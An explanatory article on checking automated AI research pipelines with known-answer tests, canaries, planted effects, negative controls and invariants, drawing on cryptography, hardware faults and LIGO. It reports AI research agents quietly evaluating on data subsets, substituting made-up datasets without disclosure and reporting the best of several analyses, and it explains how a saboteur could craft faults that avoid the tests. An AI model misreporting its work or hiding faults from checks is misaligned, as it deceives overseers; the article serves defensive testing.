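# Known-answer tests, canary experiments and invariant checks for automated research pipelines

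## The research pipeline, the corrupted component and the four kinds of check

An automated research pipeline is a chain of steps, run largely by software or AI agents, that turns a research question into a reported result. An AI agent here is a language model that can plan a task, write and run code, and choose its next step from the output. Known-answer tests, canary experiments and invariant checks are methods for checking whether such a pipeline works correctly. The idea comes from laboratory practice, where a technician tests a balance with a known weight before trusting it with an unknown sample. Automated research needs similar checks because many experiments depend on the same few pieces of software, and a fault in one piece can make every result that depends on it wrong without making any of them look odd.

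### From a question to a reported result

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies two open-source systems that carry out entire machine-learning studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It describes four stages in the work of such systems: generating a hypothesis, running experiments, writing a paper and reviewing it. Most of the shared components are in the second stage. An agent first chooses datasets and plans a comparison. A data loader reads the datasets and converts them to a form the training code accepts, and a training library adjusts the model. An evaluation harness then runs the trained model on a fixed set of test items and collects its answers. A grader, often itself a language model, marks each answer, and a script calculates a rate from the marks. The agent compares the rates and writes up what it found.

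The agent writes some of this code new for each study. The loader, training library, harness and grader are usually shared across studies, because rewriting them each time would be slow and make studies hard to compare. An upstream component is a part like these, whose output many later steps use.

Both systems in the study have a real fault in an upstream component, the internal reward function that scores finished experiments and picks which to report. Luo and colleagues took five finished candidates, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their scores on the test set, the data that researchers hold back for the final measurement. They left the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound selector would have kept its choice, but the reward functions favoured candidates with strong test scores, even where the other scores were weak. Selecting on the test set inflates the reported figure,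 much as a student's mark rises if he sits an exam five times and hands in the best attempt. Even if each experiment is sound, the bias reaches every paper because they all go through the same selector.

### How much research already runs this way

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that the model completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

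These figures are self-reported. Anthropic compiled the 26% from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The company also concedes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, as Business Today notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders can confirm little of this. The nonprofit METR spent weeks with the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it measured the speed of development rather than AI's share of the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The exact percentage matters less here than the number of agents, because with tens of thousands at work, no human reads more than a small fraction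 of what they do.

### A harness that loses failures

Suppose a laboratory uses AI agents to compare methods of safety training, which is meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. Each agent trains a model with one method, then calls the laboratory's shared evaluation harness. The harness sends the model 1,000 harmful requests. A grader marks each refusal as a pass and each harmful answer as a failure, and the harness reports the failure rate.

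If an answer is too long for the grader to finish within its time limit, the harness discards it without a warning and calculates the rate from the rest. This sometimes removes detailed harmful answers but never refusals, which are short.

Method A doesn't make the model safer, but it happens to make its answers longer. The model gives 200 harmful answers, as it did before the training, and 120 of them now exceed the limit. Method B reduces the harmful answers from 200 to 120, all short enough for the grader.

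| Model | True failures in 1,000 requests | Answers dropped | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 200 | 0 | 200 of 1,000, or 20.0% |
| Method A (useless) | 200 | 120 | 80 of 880, or 9.1% |
| Method B (effective) | 120 | 0 | 120 of 1,000, or 12.0% |

The agents therefore report that Method A more than halves the failure rate and beats Method B. No significance test will catch the mistake, because the gap between 20.0% and 9.1% is almost seven times its standard error. The standard error measures only chance variation between runs, so it doesn't account for the long answers that the harness loses in every run.

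A shared fault can also make every study wrong at once, even when the expected number of wrong studies is the same as with independent faults. If forty studies each have an independent 5% chance of a serious error, about two will be wrong, give or take one or two, and where several studies address the same question, the sound ones will contradict the faulty ones. If all forty instead use one harness that has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the expected number of wrong studies is still two, but the actual number is either none or forty, and in the bad case the forty may well agree with one another. Replication by a second agent doesn't help if that agent calls the same harness. The error also affects later work, because the laboratory trains its next model with Method A and later agents adopt it as the baseline that new methods have to beat.

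### Four ways round a missing answer

Results from new research cannot be checked against the correct answers, because nobody knows them yet. If anyone had known the failure rate under Method A, the experiment would have been pointless. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling right output from wrong.

The usual substitute is to read the work, which helps only in part. Luo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a study contained one of the methodological faults they were looking for. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Human readers are scarcer. Raj writes that an automated monitor at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them go to a person. That monitor looks for dangerous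 behaviour by agents, which does not occur in the example.

The four checks test the pipeline in situations where people know what should happen, setting the new result aside at least at first. They differ in where that knowledge comes from.

In a known-answer test, the tester knows the correct result because they prepared the input. For example, they store 1,000 answers, mark them by hand, find 200 harmful ones and feed the whole batch to the harness, which should report exactly 20.0% as harmful. The test involves no training, so it takes little compute and can run every hour. But it covers only the harness and the grader, and it finds the lost answers only if some harmful answers in the batch are long. A canary experiment is a small experiment with a known outcome that the laboratory routinely runs through the live pipeline alongside real work, so it also tests the loader, the training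 library and that day's settings.

To reproduce a reference result, the laboratory takes an earlier, trusted measurement, such as the 20% failure rate of the model without safety training, and tests whether the pipeline obtains it again. This takes less labour than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to run them to reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. However, the check is only as reliable as the earlier measurement, which is no use as a reference if the same faulty harness produced it. In the example, the check would pass for a different reason, because the model without safety training gives short answers, so the harness loses none of them and reports 20% again.

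A planted effect is a synthetic effect of known size and direction that someone adds to the data or the model to check whether the pipeline finds it. Here an engineer could take 50 requests that the Method A model refuses and replace each refusal with a harmful answer of the length that model tends to write. The failure count should rise by 50. If the harness loses three in five of these answers, as it does with the others, the count rises by only 20. The engineer does not need to know the true failure rate, because only the change in the count matters. The counterpart is a negative control, a run in which no effect exists, so any effect the pipeline reports is an error. The simplest case is comparing a model with an identical copy.

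An invariant is a relation that must hold in every correct run, whatever the result, so checking it requires no prepared answer. The harness sent out 1,000 requests, so the grader should have marked 1,000 answers, but under Method A it marked 880. One line of code comparing the two counts would have stopped the run. Because the check runs on the real experiment, it works even if nobody guessed that long answers would cause trouble. It would miss a fault that leaves the total unchanged. For example, a grader that marked long harmful answers as refusals would still return 1,000 marks.

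Luo and colleagues used a relation of this sort. They took a dataset with clean labels and flipped 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. An honest test score could then hardly exceed 70%, whatever the method, because even a perfect rule disagrees with every flipped label. In twenty runs with either 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71.0% where the limit was 70%. The researchers read the code and found that the system had evaluated its method on only a subset of the data. In another run, the system made up a synthetic dataset and scored 66%. Because that score was below the ceiling, only inspection revealed the substitution. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed what the system had done.

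### Triggers, and faults that someone intends

Two numbers describe how good a check is. The detection rate is the probability that the check fails when the component is corrupt. The false alarm rate is the probability that it fails when the component is sound. Either rate is easy to perfect at the expense of the other. For example, a check that always fails has a detection rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%. False alarms become a practical problem when the result being checked depends on chance. If the untrained model gives a harmful answer to each of 1,000 requests with probability 20%, a rerun will produce about 200 harmful answers but rarely exactly 200. A check that passes only at exactly 200 would fail about 97% of the time even when the component is sound. Checks on such results therefore need a tolerance band, which is a range around the known answer within which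 a run passes.

A check's detection rate depends on the fault, because most flaws are active only under a certain condition, called the trigger. In the example, the trigger is an answer too long for the grader to finish. If a share p of inputs meets the trigger, a test with n randomly chosen inputs will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Under Method A, 120 answers in 1,000 meet the trigger, so p is 0.12, and a hand-marked sample of 20 answers from that run would have a 92% chance of containing at least one that the harness loses. A sample from the untrained model would contain none, even with 20,000 answers.

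That calculation fits accidental faults best. A programmer who set the time limit too low did not do so with the laboratory's tests in mind, so the trigger was not aimed at any of them. Many faults in automated research are of this kind. When Luo and colleagues had Agent Laboratory choose from a list of twenty benchmarks, which they shuffled each time, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. This is a bad way to pick benchmarks, but there is no reason to suspect it was deliberate.

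Deliberate corruption comes from a person or an AI agent who wants the result to be wrong. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) defines sabotage for its auditors as any deliberate action that would cause an experiment to produce incorrect headline results, excluding mistakes that the researcher caught and corrected. As the title indicates, auditors have trouble catching sabotage even when they read the research from beginning to end. The motive may not be visible in the code either. The same low time limit could come from a careless engineer or from one who knew that Method A produces long answers and wanted it to win.

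For the checks, accidental and deliberate faults differ in their triggers. An accidental trigger is unrelated to the tests, so a sample that resembles real work will meet it about as often as real work does. Someone who knows the tests can choose a trigger that occurs in real work but never in the tests, which makes the fault an off-canary flaw. The harness may still lose 12% of real answers, but p is zero in the tests, so the detection rate is also zero, however large n becomes.

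## Rerunning experiments whose outcome is known

To use a known experiment as a test, a laboratory chooses the experiment, establishes its answer, sets a tolerance band, runs the experiment through the live pipeline and logs the outcome. Makers of cryptographic equipment and operators of data centres have long done this with small calculations instead of experiments. Most problems arise in establishing the answer and setting the tolerance band.

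### Choosing the experiment and establishing its answer

A useful experiment is small enough to run routinely, uses the same upstream components as real work, and has a result that would change if one of them broke. The model without safety training doesn't meet the last condition for the harness that loses long answers, because its result would stay the same. A small model that gives long harmful answers would make a better canary, once people have graded a set of its answers.

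Sometimes the correct outcome can be calculated. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). If an engineer makes a model give equal probability to all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the loss must be ln 50,000, or 10.82, on any text. If one position in five is padding, added to bring short texts up to a standard length, and the code wrongly includes each padded position in the average as a loss of zero, the reported loss falls to 8.66 and the test fails.

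A person can also solve a tiny case by hand. For example, suppose a model predicts y as w times x, where w is its only weight. It starts with w = 1 and trains on one data point, x = 2 and y = 6. The prediction is 2, and the gradient of the squared error is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves w to 2.6. If a training library returns 2.92 instead, it has taken the step twice.

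Larger experiments rarely have answers of this kind, so the laboratory uses its archived runs or a published result instead. Archived runs show the typical result and its spread, but they can only reveal what has changed since they were made. A published result comes from other people's software and hardware, which makes a shared fault less likely. But papers seldom include every setting, so the band has to be wider, and an AI agent may recall a published figure from its training instead of computing it.

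The laboratory should set the acceptance band before the run, because anyone who has seen the result may be tempted to choose a band that includes it. The run has to use the same software versions, machines and job queue as real work. A run in a separate test environment that still has last month's data loader will miss any fault in this month's. The log should record the result, the band, the machine and the version of every component. It should include passing runs, because the last pass helps to date the start of a fault.

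### Self-tests in cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is hardware or software that encrypts, signs or hashes data. Modules that US federal agencies rely on must meet the FIPS 140-3 standard, which requires each module to test its approved algorithms before using them. In the usual test, the module runs the algorithm on a stored input and compares the output with a stored answer. SHA-256, for example, turns any message into a 256-bit hash, and the hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf. The correct output is exact, so the test needs no tolerance band. If the output differs from the stored answer by even one bit, the module must enter an error state and stop its cryptographic work.

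NIST's FIPS 140-3 guidance used to mention two alternatives to the known-answer test, a comparison test and a fault-detection test. NIST removed the references in August 2024 because the alternatives are impractical in most cases, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. In practice, this leaves the known-answer test as the normal method.

The required tests are small. According to the comments in *fips140 selftests*, a source file written with the older FIPS 140-2 in mind, one stored input per algorithm is enough, and any known-good implementation can supply the answer. Developers who want assurance about the code itself run more tests. In *lib/crypto*, a patch to the Linux kernel, Biggers (2025) added a self-test for the SHA-3 hash function that runs when the computer starts. He explained that this test was only for FIPS and that the actual correctness tests were in a separate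 suite.

A single test input exposes more errors in a hash function than in other code. One wrong constant in SHA-256 changes the whole output, so even the input "abc" reveals it. But SHA-256 processes messages in 64-byte blocks, and "abc" fits into one. Code that mishandles the transition between blocks would pass the test and give wrong hashes for most real files. Full coverage is difficult even in cryptography. In April 2025 NIST turned a requirement for the self-tests of its new post-quantum algorithms into a recommendation, because it is difficult to test every path on which the algorithm rejects a value. A single input reveals even less about research code, since a grader that fails on long answers may mark every short one correctly.

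### Processors that are wrong for some operands

Processors can also fail on some inputs and work on others. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error or leaving a log entry. Two papers from 2021 brought the problem to wide attention. One of them, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, 2021), described "mercurial cores", processing units that occasionally miscalculate although they passed the manufacturer's tests. According to a reader's notes on the paper, both Google and Facebook (now Meta) were finding a few of these cores per several thousand machines.

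*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook. Both accounts suggest a rate of roughly one in a thousand, so a cluster of 10,000 machines would include about ten bad ones. The faults at Facebook were repeatable, whereas earlier research had mostly studied random errors caused by radiation. They were also far more common than the rate of about one in a million that fault-injection studies had given for silent errors in processors.

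The paper traces the disappearance of files from a database to one processor core. Before decompressing a stored file, a program calculated its size using a function that raises one number to the power of another, and it skipped any file of size zero. For some files that were not empty, the function returned zero, so the program skipped them. The system logs of the machine responsible showed no errors. The engineers reproduced the failure on that machine, then ran the program in a single thread and found that the errors always came from core 59, and only for certain numbers. They then cut 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to 60 that still reproduced the fault.

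| Calculation, rounded down | Correct result | Result on core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to the power 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 to the power 52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1 to the power 53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1 to the power 68 | 652 | 0 |
| 1.1 to the power 78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1 to the power 107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |

A known-answer test that used the power 52 or 78 would have passed on this core every time. The fault is an off-canary flaw relative to such a test, although nobody designed it to be one. An accidental fault's trigger is unrelated to the tests, so they may hit it by chance, but this helps only if they cover many inputs. Running the power 52 a thousand times covers only one operand. If one operand in a thousand triggers a fault, a test needs about 3,000 different random operands for a 95% chance of detecting it.

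Dixit and colleagues therefore recommend random inputs where time allows. Machines that are under maintenance, or that a scheduler periodically takes out of service, can run long tests of this kind. Machines in use can run very short tests alongside real work. In each case, the operator compares the results with known reference values. The engineers also turned the 60 lines into a test for the whole fleet and found more faulty machines. A research laboratory can likewise turn every fault it diagnoses into a permanent canary.

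*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that processors and AI accelerators still produce silent errors in production despite extensive validation. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the training loss stayed close to normal while the model's weights drifted away from the values a correct computation would have given. A training canary that records only the final loss would therefore probably pass on a faulty machine. To catch the drift, the canary has to compare the weights after a fixed number of steps with weights from a different machine.

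Other faults are more visible. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes sudden spikes in the loss and in the size of the gradient, as well as results that are not valid numbers (NaN). Its method recomputes the latest training step when it detects such signs, which limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. But the paper also notes that corruption may look like harmless numerical noise, and this kind of detector cannot catch corruption that shows none of these signs.

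In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors while training two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, to find out which calculations most need protection. In the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, the persistent damage came from errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token. In the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, the location of the error mattered much less than the numerical scale of the gradients. Recomputing the query and key calculations, together with two safeguards that need less computation, kept training close to normal and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often real hardware makes them.

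### Tolerance when correct runs differ

Most machine-learning experiments do not give the same result twice. A training run starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Fixing the seed removes this variation, but results often still differ slightly because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If the laboratory can also fix the order of addition, it can require an exact match, which makes the test very sensitive. But an exact-match test can fail after a harmless software update, and a fixed seed tests only one of the many paths that training can take.

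Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they move a model to a new computer or compiler. Rounding differences grow until the simulated weather is completely different, though the climate, meaning the long-run averages, should stay the same. Since 2015, users of the Community Earth System Model, maintained by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, have been able to check this with an ensemble consistency test. In the original version, scientists run 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine, identical except for a change of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees in the starting temperatures. They take yearly global averages of more than a hundred variables, reduce them to 50 uncorrelated combinations, and compute the mean and standard deviation of each.

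They then run the model three times on the new machine. A combination fails in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from its mean. About two of the 50 combinations will fail in any one run by chance, so the test as a whole fails only if at least three combinations each fail in two or more of the three runs. This keeps the false alarm rate to about half a percent. The design is useful for an AI laboratory because the spread of correct runs sets the tolerance, which an engineer might otherwise guess. The test only checks that the new machine's results are consistent with the trusted machine's, so it will miss an error in the original model.

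A single score needs only a simple tolerance band. Suppose a canary trains a small model and measures its accuracy, and 20 reference runs with different seeds have a mean of 71.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Quality engineers usually place control limits, the edges of the tolerance band, three standard deviations either side of the mean, which here gives 68.8 and 73.6. If the scores are normally distributed, a sound pipeline will score outside these limits in 0.27% of runs. A laboratory that runs ten such canaries a day, or 3,650 a year, should therefore expect about ten false alarms annually.

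If a faulty data loader lowers the true mean by 1.6 points, to 69.6, the lower limit of 68.8 is only one standard deviation below the new mean, and a single run falls below it about 16% of the time. The laboratory will probably miss the fault on the first run, but each later run has the same 16% chance of catching it if the fault persists.

Averaging several runs makes the test much more likely to catch the fault. The mean of four runs has a standard deviation of 0.8/√4 = 0.4, so the limits narrow to 70.0 and 72.4. The faulty mean of 69.6 is one standard deviation below the lower limit, and the test catches the fault about 84% of the time. In general, the chance of detecting a shift of size d with the mean of n runs is close to Φ(d√n/s − 3), where s is the standard deviation of a single run and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

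| Runs averaged | Control limits | Chance of catching a 1.6-point shift | Chance of catching a 0.8-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 to 73.6 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 70.0 to 72.4 | 84% | 16% |
| 16 | 70.6 to 71.8 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many runs, so the laboratory should first decide what size of error would change its conclusions. A canary that reliably detects a shift of 1.6 points is good enough if the real experiments compare methods that differ by five points, but not if the methods differ by half a point.

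The estimate of ten false alarms assumes that the mean of 71.2 and the standard deviation of 0.8 are exact. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2. If it is 1.0, the limits of 68.8 and 73.6 are only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the laboratory will have about 60 false alarms a year. More reference runs would narrow this uncertainty, and they take less work than investigating 60 alarms.

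### Bad references and moving limits

Suppose the data loader was already dropping training examples when the laboratory made its 20 reference runs, and that this lowered the mean by 1.6 points. The canary will pass until someone repairs the loader. The true mean then rises to 72.8, and the mean of four runs has an 84% chance of setting off an alarm. A team that trusts its reference may then undo the repair. At least one canary should therefore have an answer from outside the pipeline, such as a derivation or a case solved by hand. Where neither is possible, separate software can generate the expected value. Biggers did this for the Linux self-test, whose stored answer comes from a Python script outside the kernel's code.

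A good reference loses its value if the team widens the band whenever the canary fails. Moving the limits from three standard deviations to four lowers the chance of catching the 1.6-point shift from 84% to 50% with the mean of four runs, and from 16% to 2% with one run. Each widening seems reasonable at the time because many alarms are false and each takes somebody a morning to investigate. Adding recent canary runs to the reference set is a less obvious form of the same mistake, because the band then moves with any slow drift. The team should change a limit only after finding the cause of the alarm, and it should record the old limit, the new one and the reason. An AI agent whose task is to get a job through the pipeline shouldn't have permission to edit the band.

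### Wrong answer keys

The stored answer may also be wrong from the start, even when experts wrote it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and each has a single answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them in May 2026, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

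The harm from a bad answer key depends on how the laboratory uses it. If a third of the answers are wrong, a perfect solver can score only about 67%, and someone who expected 100% would blame the model or the grader. A canary that compares today's score with last month's is less affected by these errors, because the same wrong answers lower both scores. The correction of FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency blog post and a weak source. Even in comparisons over time, a bad key makes part of the test useless, because an item that marks correct answers wrong can't show when the pipeline stops answering correctly.

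When a new canary fails on its first run, the laboratory should suspect the answer key as well as the pipeline. A second person can usually settle which is wrong by working out the answer without seeing the key. If the key later turns out to be wrong, a pass also deserves some suspicion, because a model that gave the same wrong answer may have recalled it from its training data.

### Right answers from a wrong mechanism

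A pipeline can also reach the correct answer through faulty steps, most simply when two errors cancel. For example, a bug in the training library might lower the score by 1.6 points while an evaluation harness that skips difficult test items raises it by 1.6, so the canary still scores 71.2. The laboratory can guard against this by also setting limits on intermediate values, such as the training loss and the number of test items.

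AI agents also explain their results, and later agents may build on those explanations. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of muons and electrons passing a light detector in ice. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish the two. Eulig already knew one good measure, the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. When the particles pass ten metres from the detector, this share is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

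Five agents had to find a measure for themselves, and none chose this one as its main result. Three of them calculated something similar, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At ten metres this share separated the particles well, at 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed this to electrons producing a sharper burst of early light, but the reverse is true. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretch the time range, leaving most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts are about equal, the difference disappeared.

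Eulig found a correct-looking result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. These runs show that the problem occurs, but there are too few of them to estimate how common it is. All of them used one simulation, and Eulig alone judged the explanations.

In another part of the study, Eulig gave five agents the formula for the good measure, and all five calculated it correctly and noticed that it becomes unreliable at 25 metres. Most canaries also specify the method and ask the pipeline to carry it out. Passing one is therefore evidence that the agents can execute a given analysis, but little evidence of whether they choose sound analyses on their own.

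Eulig proposes catching wrong explanations by testing them under changed conditions. The checker uses the agent's explanation to predict which of two quantities should be larger at a setting the agent did not use as evidence, then compares the prediction with simulated data from that setting. This exposed four of the seven cases. Calculating the known good measure on the agents' own data exposed the other three, but this check requires already knowing a good measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so their combined success on all seven is not an estimate of how well they would work on new cases.

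A laboratory can apply the same idea to a canary by running the known experiment at two settings with different correct answers. For the particle experiment, these would be ten metres, where the early light separates muons from electrons, and 25 metres, where there are too few photons for a reliable answer. An agent that relied on photon counts could pass at ten metres, but its explanation would fail at 25. An agent with a wrong explanation that happens to fit both distances would still pass.

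## Planting synthetic effects and running controls without an effect

Planted effects and negative controls can test the pipeline even on the data of a new study, where nobody knows the answer, whereas canary experiments only test it on settled questions.

### How to plant an effect

The tester first chooses the size and direction of the effect. The size should be close to the smallest effect that would matter in the real study, because a pipeline that detects a 40-point drop may still miss a five-point one. The direction should vary across tests. An agent that expects safety training to help may accept any improvement and look for bugs only when the model gets worse, and a tester who plants only improvements would miss this bias.

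The tester then inserts the effect as far upstream as possible, because a planted effect tests only the steps after it. In the harness example, the engineer replaced 50 refusals with long harmful answers just before grading. This exposes the lost answers, but not faults in the data loader or the training library. To test those too, the engineer could mix harmful examples into the training data, so that the trained model is less safe. But nobody knows in advance how many more harmful answers that model will give, so people have to grade a sample by hand to estimate the size of the planted effect.

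Physicists who look for dark matter have a further reason to plant simulated signals early in the pipeline. Their detectors record very small deposits of energy, and a weak signal often arrives at the same moment as a burst of noise, so the detector registers one larger event instead of two. Adding simulated signals to the finished list of events would miss this merging. Li (2024), in *Modeling the Differential Rate for Signal Interactions in Coincidence with Noise Fluctuations*, showed that adding them to the raw data stream, before software picks out events, gives the correct net change in recorded events.

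Next, the tester runs the same analysis with and without the plant and subtracts one result from the other. *First Limits on Light Dark Matter Interactions* (2025) used this method to measure how the detector and software respond to a signal at a series of energies from 0.361 to 30 electronvolts. Any real dark-matter signal in the data would be in both versions, so the subtraction removes it.

The ratio of the recovered effect to the planted one is more useful than a pass or fail result. A ratio near 0.4 suggests that the pipeline loses three-fifths of the affected cases, as the harness does with long answers, while a ratio near −1 suggests that someone has swapped the two groups. After the comparison, the tester restores the original data.

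### How many items a plant needs

Suppose a model answers 90% of test items correctly and the tester plants a drop to 85%. The pipeline compares two arms of n items each, one with the planted drop and one without. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)/n), or √(0.2175/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the pipeline reports any difference larger than 1.96 standard errors.

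Power is the probability that a test finds a real effect. A power of 80% requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. That gives n = (2.80/0.05)² × 0.2175, or about 680 items in each arm. With 200 items per arm, the standard error is 3.3 points and the power is Φ(0.05/0.033 − 1.96), so a sound pipeline finds the effect only about a third of the time.

| Planted fall in accuracy | Items per arm for 80% power | Power with 200 per arm | Power with 680 per arm |
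|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 | 81% | over 99% |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 | 33% | 80% |
| 90% to 87.5% | about 2,500 | 12% | 31% |

Failing to detect a planted effect is therefore weak evidence of a fault when the test is small. If the tester thinks there is a 10% chance that the pipeline has a fault that would hide the effect completely, a miss with 200 items per arm should raise that chance to only 14%, because a sound pipeline would also miss the effect two times in three. A miss with 680 items per arm should raise it from 10% to 36%.

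Checking the size of the effect takes more data than finding it. With 680 items per arm, the measured fall will usually be within 3.5 points of the true one, so a sound pipeline could report a true fall of 5 points as anything from 1.5 to 8.5. To reliably detect that a pipeline has halved the effect, the tester needs roughly four times as many items.

The test needs fewer samples when both arms can use the same answers. Suppose an engineer takes 200 stored answers, of which 180 are correct, and spoils ten of the correct ones in a copy. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, as before, but the two versions differ only in those ten answers. A grader that marks consistently should find exactly ten more errors in the copy, so even one missing error is a reason to investigate. This tests only the grader and the steps after it. Comparing two separately trained models still takes the larger samples, because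 they give different answers to many items.

### Controls without an effect

Besides comparing a model with its own copy, a tester can create a negative control by shuffling the labels that show which method produced each answer in a real experiment. This removes any real difference between the methods but leaves the answers unchanged, including their length and oddities.

At the 5% level, a sound pipeline will report an effect in about one of every 20 runs on data with no effect. A single false finding therefore doesn't show that a pipeline is faulty, and the tester needs to count false findings over many runs. This is especially useful for testing AI agents, which can try several analyses and report the best. If an agent tries five independent analyses of data with no effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In 40 such runs, a sound pipeline should produce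 about two false findings and this agent about nine. If a laboratory investigates whenever 40 runs produce six or more false findings, it will investigate the sound pipeline about 1% of the time and the agent about 92% of the time.

The control also has to closely resemble the real analysis. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos, an AI system that searches the literature and analyses data. They compared the genes in each hypothesis with genes picked at random. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a few random genes can predict an outcome fairly well, and a nonzero correlation is weak evidence for a hypothesis. One hypothesis clearly did better than random genes, one was plausible but uncertain, and one did no better. Three cases are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong, but they show that a comparison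 with random genes can catch a false hypothesis that rerunning the same analysis would miss.

### LIGO's blind injection

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) measures tiny distortions of space with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. In 2010 nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly, so the analysts had no real example to test their methods on. They agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add false signals, known as blind injections, to the data from the observing run of July 2009 to October 2010. According to LIGO's account of the exercise, the colleagues could add one signal, several or none, and the answer would stay in an envelope until the search was over.

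The other scientists knew who the injectors were, but not whether they would plant a signal, when, or what it would be. The journalist Nicola Twilley, quoted in the blog post *Certainty is a contact sport*, puts the number of injectors at four. They planted false signals by moving the detectors' mirrors, so the signals passed through the instrument as well as the software.

On 16 September 2010, the alert software picked up a strong signal about a minute after it arrived. Its pitch rose as physicists expect when two very dense objects spiral into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They alerted several telescopes, which found no afterglow. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog "GW event"!* gives signal-to-noise ratios of 15 at one LIGO detector and 10 at the other.

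Six months of analysis followed. Analysts estimated how often noise alone would produce such an event by shifting the data from one detector in time relative to the other. A real wave reaches both detectors within about a hundredth of a second, so any match between the shifted recordings has to be a coincidence. This negative control, made from real data, gave a false alarm rate of less than one in 7,000 years. The analysts also looked for an instrumental fault that could affect two sites thousands of kilometres apart, and found none.

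The collaboration wrote a paper announcing evidence for a direct detection. An independent committee reviewed the work, and the collaboration's members voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, about 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on a video link watched as the envelope was opened, revealing that the Big Dog was a planted signal.

The search had found the signal and recovered its shape well. However, the analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the injectors had simulated a black hole and a neutron star. The analysts also had the wrong position in the sky. Within hours the team traced both problems to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the waveform and reversed the sign of the signal sent to one detector. In the slides *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, Hayama (2011), a member of the collaboration, likewise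 attributes the reversed sign in one data stream to old code. Analysts locate a source by comparing the signals at different detectors, so the reversal pointed them to the wrong part of the sky. When they allowed for the two errors, they recovered the right values.

A planted effect can therefore be wrong, just as an answer key can. Someone other than its maker should check it with separate software before anyone inserts it. Otherwise, researchers may see a mismatch and spend a long time looking for a fault in a correct pipeline.

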